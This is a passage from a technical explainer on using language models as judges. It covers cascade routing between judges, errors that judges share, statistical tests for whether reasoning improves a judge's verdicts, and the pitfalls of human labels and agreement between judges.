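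If all the judges are too strict, they will often agree by coincidence, so the researchers calculated how much repetition to expect from coincidence alone. They measured how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and the same human label. If the errors were otherwise independent, 50.3% of the verdicts would have repeated Jev's. High reasoning effort did not reduce the repetition (97.2%), and more expensive models from the same companies barely reduced it (94.8%).

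A cascade keeps these errors because Jev is confident about them. Escalating them wouldn't help, since the second judge would give the same answer. To beat the second judge, the cascade has to keep Jev's answer on items that only Jev gets right, and the best cascade on each graded panel kept at most 14 of those.

With these fast, cheaper reasoning judges as the second stage, cascades that started with Jev never beat a panel's best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. When they chose it on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, the largest gain was 2.5 points. With the default settings, the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of nine panels.

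On seven of the nine panels, a cascade that matched the best reasoning judge cost less than half as much. The number fell to four when the reasoning judges read the whole rubric at once, which is cheaper to begin with. On the learner essays, cascades saved almost nothing because Jev's confidence was unrelated to whether its judgments were correct.

The Decider gave similar results. The reasoning judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent, and its cascades gained at most 1.7 points with the same judges. The gains were small partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six panels.

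The 96.0% figure comes from an extreme sample. Over all of Jev's errors, repetition was 9 to 34 percentage points above the expected rate, depending on the panel. Many of the confident errors are also debatable. Of the 84, 72 came from panels with several human raters, and the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of those 72.

### Which errors can a second judge correct?

The LLMBar result doesn't contradict this objection. Subramanian asked whether a cascade could match Opus for less money, and on LLMBar it did. But it didn't beat the best single judge there, which was the question Rao and Callison-Burch asked.

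But the benchmarks differ in how many of the first judge's errors the second one corrects. For the two cascades with Opus, we can work out this number from Subramanian's figures for an ideal router, which escalates exactly the right pairs. That router would have reached 95.8% on LLMBar, so Opus must correct 5.8 of the Decider's 10 points of error.

| Benchmark | First judge → second judge | First judge's errors that the second gets right |
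|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Decider → Opus 5.5 | 85% |
| JudgeBench | Jev → GPT-6 | 80% |
| LLMBar | Decider → Opus 5.5 | 58% |
| Learner essays | Decider → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% |

Shared errors occur on JudgeBench too. Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. Both misjudged the same 15 pairs, about three times as many as chance would predict. The cascade still worked because GPT-6 made so few errors overall.

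The likely reason is that the errors differ in kind. A wrong answer on JudgeBench contains a mistake that a judge can find by working through the problem, and on LLMBar the worse response usually breaks an instruction in the prompt. The human reviewer's verdicts on 69 disputed JudgeBench pairs support this, as the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. On the essays, many errors probably occur because neither judge knows the raters' unwritten standard.

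The strength of the second judge may explain part of the difference. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 were among the strongest models available, while Rao and Callison-Burch used cheaper models, none of them a company's best. Their more expensive judges barely helped, but two of those three were older than the models they replaced. If the errors come from not knowing the raters' standard, even a top model would repeat them, and a person who knows how the raters graded would be a better second stage for the essays.

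## How can you test whether your own judge needs reasoning?

A developer can run the same judge with and without reasoning on the same hand-labelled items, then look at the items where the two verdicts differ. Detecting a gain of a few points takes several hundred items. Even a large sample can mislead if items are labelled with a single answer when people could defend several.

### Running the comparison

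1. Take a random sample of the texts the judge will see in use. Have people label them without seeing any model's verdict, and have at least two people label some of the same items.
2. Run one model on every item with reasoning off and again with reasoning on, keeping the prompt, the permitted verdicts and all other settings the same.
3. Count the items that only the direct verdict gets right and the items that only the reasoned verdict gets right.
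4. Read the items on which the verdicts differ, without knowing which mode gave which verdict.

The last step can change the conclusion. If the reasoned verdicts match the labels more often mostly because they apply a rule that the prompt leaves out, adding that rule to the prompt may cost less than reasoning. If a verdict that disagrees with the label looks correct, the label may be wrong.

Models may still reason in the visible answer when thinking is off, as Lei and colleagues found, so the responses need checking. They may also reason very little when thinking is on. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models and reports that thinking mode used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude and 2,639 for Qwen3.5. If a judge barely reasoned, the test can't show whether longer reasoning would help.

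Some verdicts will change by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges' scores for the same text varied between runs, almost arbitrarily in the worst case. Running the direct mode twice shows how often this happens. If two direct runs differ on 6% of items, and the direct and reasoned runs differ on 8%, most of the differences between direct and reasoned verdicts are probably due to chance.

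*OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark about what characters in stories believe, uses a judge to decide whether a belief that a model extracted from a story matches one on a reference list. The researchers compared judge settings on 21 stories that people had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels 85.8% of the time without thinking and 85.4% with it. GPT-5 agreed 87.8% of the time at low effort and 87.9% at medium, so the researchers kept the cheaper settings. The choice of model mattered far more, since Llama-3.3 70B agreed only 75.9% of the time.

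### How many items are enough?

Suppose a judge labels 400 items in both modes, with these results:

| | Reasoned verdict right | Reasoned verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict right | 332 | 12 |
| Direct verdict wrong | 28 | 28 |

Accuracy is 86% without reasoning and 90% with it, a gain of 4 points. The whole gain comes from the 40 items that only one mode got right. If the modes were equally accurate, each of those items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split is:

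$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(28-12)^2}{40} = 6.4$$

Here $b$ is the number of items that only the reasoned verdict got right, and $c$ is the number that only the direct verdict got right. The p-value is about 0.01, so a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 100 tests if reasoning made no difference. The exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.017.

With 100 items and a split of 7 to 3, the gain is still 4 points, but the exact p-value is 0.34. Ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly −2 to 10 points, compared with 1 to 7 points for the larger sample. The smaller sample is therefore too small to show whether the setting is useless or very useful.

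In a small test, a gap of several percentage points can come from a single case. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts for predicting court rulings. One prompt was right 82% of the time and the other two 77%, but the test had only 22 cases, so the difference was one case.

Ignoring the pairing also wastes information. If a developer treated the 86% and the 90% as results from two separate samples of 400 items, the p-value would be about 0.08.

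For about an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 0.05 level, the number of items needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{8d}{g^2}$$

where $g$ is the gain and $d$ is the share of items that only one mode gets right. If $d$ is 10%, a 4-point gain takes about 500 items and a 2-point gain about 2,000. A 10-point gain with $d$ at 15% takes only about 120.

Random variation makes a gain harder to detect because it raises $d$ without raising $g$. If 100 of the 400 verdicts had differed, split 58 to 42, the gain would still have been 4 points, but the p-value would have been 0.11. Averaging several runs of each mode reduces this variation.

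When labelling costs more than running the models, a developer can first run the judge with and without reasoning, then label only the items on which the verdicts differ. If the two verdicts are the same, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. If the verdicts differ on 200 of 2,000 items, 200 labels are enough to measure the gain from reasoning. Measuring the overall accuracy of either mode takes a separate random sample.

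McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. Ten rubric verdicts on one essay are not, because a judge that misreads the essay may get several of them wrong. A bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole essays at random, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the modes each time. After several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the differences give a 95% confidence interval. *OmniToM* resamples whole stories this way. The method also works for differences in kappa or rank correlation, which McNemar's test can't handle.

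A statistically clear gain may still not be worth the cost. A gain of 4 percentage points means one more correct verdict in every 25. If reasoning adds one cent to the cost of each verdict, each additional correct verdict costs 25 cents.

### What human labels can and can't show

Random labelling mistakes make reasoning look less useful than it is. If people mislabel a share $e$ of yes/no items, independently of the judge's answers, a true gain of $g$ shrinks to $(1-2e)g$. With 10% of labels wrong, a split of 28 to 12 becomes about 26 to 14, and the p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.06.

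Having two people label the same items shows how much they disagree, but a small overlap gives only a rough figure. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) checked a GPT-4o judge that decided whether a model had abandoned its position under philosophical argument. People labelled 152 items, but only 30 had labels from two people. On these 30, the two people had a kappa of 0.395, and the judge's kappa with each person was between 0.405 and 0.469. The judge agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other. But with 30 items, the 95% interval for the human kappa runs from about 0.06 to 0.73, so the judge could be noticeably better or worse than a person.

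Combining several people's labels can also make a judge look better than people. Suppose a judge and six raters each give the right yes/no label 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two raters will agree on 68% of items. The majority of five raters is right 94% of the time, so the judge will agree with that majority on 77% of items. The judge seems to beat the raters by 9 points, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fair comparison leaves the sixth rater out of the majority and scores them against it, which also gives 77%.

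He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in published evaluations of judges for software engineering. In one benchmark, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. These are the results for the 200 messages on which the ratings differed most, using Krippendorff's alpha:

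| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Raters with one another | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six raters | 0.63 |
| One rater with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's lead falls from 0.23 to 0.06 with the fairer comparison, and the remaining gap could be chance.

Selecting disputed items also biases the comparison in the judge's favor, because the items are chosen because the raters disagreed on them, while the judge plays no part in the choice. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 in both programming languages tested. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That rater also beat the baseline, by 0.48 in one language and 0.39 in the other.

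Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the fair human baseline on all three benchmarks, though some of the gaps were small. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat those older judges in at most four of nine comparisons.

To get a single score that depends less on disputed items, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\, R_i - H_i)$$

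For item $i$, $H_i$ is the average distance between two human ratings, $J_i$ is the average distance between the judge's rating and a human one, and $R_i$ is the distance expected from random scoring. The judge's score on the item is $(R_i - J_i) / (R_i - H_i)$, so a random scorer gets 0 and a typical human gets 1. For example, three people might all give a summary 5 out of 5 while the judge gives it 4. If random scoring would be 2 points off on average, the judge gets (2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 0.5. An item gets no weight if people disagree on it as much as random scores would. The disputed commit messages make up half of the benchmark but only 17% of the weight.

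These biases matter less when a developer compares one judge with and without reasoning, because both modes are scored against the same labels. They can still distort the comparison when a task has several defensible answers. Suppose people could reasonably call 30 of 100 comments either toxic or harmless, and labellers who must pick one answer choose "harmless" for all 30. Judge A calls those 30 toxic and gets the other 70 right, so it scores 70%. Judge B calls the 30 harmless but gets 15 of the clear comments wrong, so it scores 85%, even though it is the only judge that gave indefensible answers. Reasoning could raise or lower measured accuracy in the same way if it changes how a model settles ambiguous cases.

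*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with nine models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced answers, where raters must pick one option, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a standard that allows several answers. In one toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge by the broader standard but the second worst by the forced-answer standard. The human data were partly simulated because the datasets contained only forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues calculated which other answers people might have accepted under a range of assumptions.

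One suggested way to repair existing data fairly cheaply is to have people rate about 100 items twice, once giving a single answer and once marking every answer they find reasonable. The ratings show how people settle on one answer in ambiguous cases, and that pattern can be used to correct the rest of the data. In a test of reasoning, labellers could mark every defensible answer on the items where the judge's verdicts with and without reasoning differ. A change from one defensible verdict to another would then count as neither a gain nor a loss.

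### Agreement between judges is not correctness

A team without human labels takes a risk if it checks its judge against other models, as the court study shows. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In four steps, the court asks whether the state interfered with the right and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all at high reasoning effort) then assessed the analyses.

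The judges matched the students 96–98% of the time on whether each step was present. When the judges rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the analysis handled each step, their rank correlations with the students' average were only 0.16 to 0.33. Yet the judges agreed with one another fairly well on thoroughness, with an alpha of 0.41, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the students'. For two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest marks to the step about a legitimate aim, while the students found the most serious weaknesses in the step about necessity.

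The steps were present about 98% of the time, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done as well. The low correlations don't prove that the judges were wrong about quality, because the alpha among the students was only 0.09. Most of the students' ratings were 4 or 5, and they were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so there were few real differences for a judge to track. The judges and the students did rank the three prompts in the same order, so the judges may be usable for comparing prompts on average. But these labels aren't enough to establish whether the judges' scores for individual analyses are right, with or without reasoning.

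### Does each task need its own test?

The advice to test every task separately goes back to JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels that is unrelated to the similarly named JudgeBench. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, used it to test 11 models. The standard prompt told the models not to explain their answers, and nine of the models also judged with a chain of thought. These are kappas for two of the strongest, first without and then with a chain of thought:

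| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, with misleading wrong answers (LLMBar) | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.92 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Toxic or manipulative prompts (ToxicChat) | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.41 → 0.37 |
| Solutions to school mathematics problems (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | 0.59 → 0.29 | 0.64 → 0.52 |

Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that chain of thought does not reliably improve a judge's agreement with people. They recommended checking a judge against human labels for each task before using it.

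The drop on mathematics is surprising, since reasoning usually helps there, but it may not reflect worse mathematical judgment. Each figure averages two yes/no labels. The spread reported with GPT-4o's averages implies kappas of about 0.84 and 0.34 without a chain of thought, and 0.83 and −0.25 with it. So agreement probably stayed about the same on one label and fell below chance on the other, which suggests a misunderstood question or a badly worded answer format. GPT-4o's numerical ratings of the same solutions had a rank correlation of 0.82 both times. Reading a few dozen of the changed verdicts would probably have revealed the cause.

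Later work supports the advice to test each task. He et al. reached the same conclusion with much newer models, and in Subramanian's tests, reasoning helped GPT-5.6 far more on JudgeBench than on LLMBar. The finding about chain of thought is more dated, because models trained to reason have since made large gains on pairs of mathematics and code answers. The benefit also depends on the model, so a team that switches judges should repeat the test and can reuse the same labelled items.
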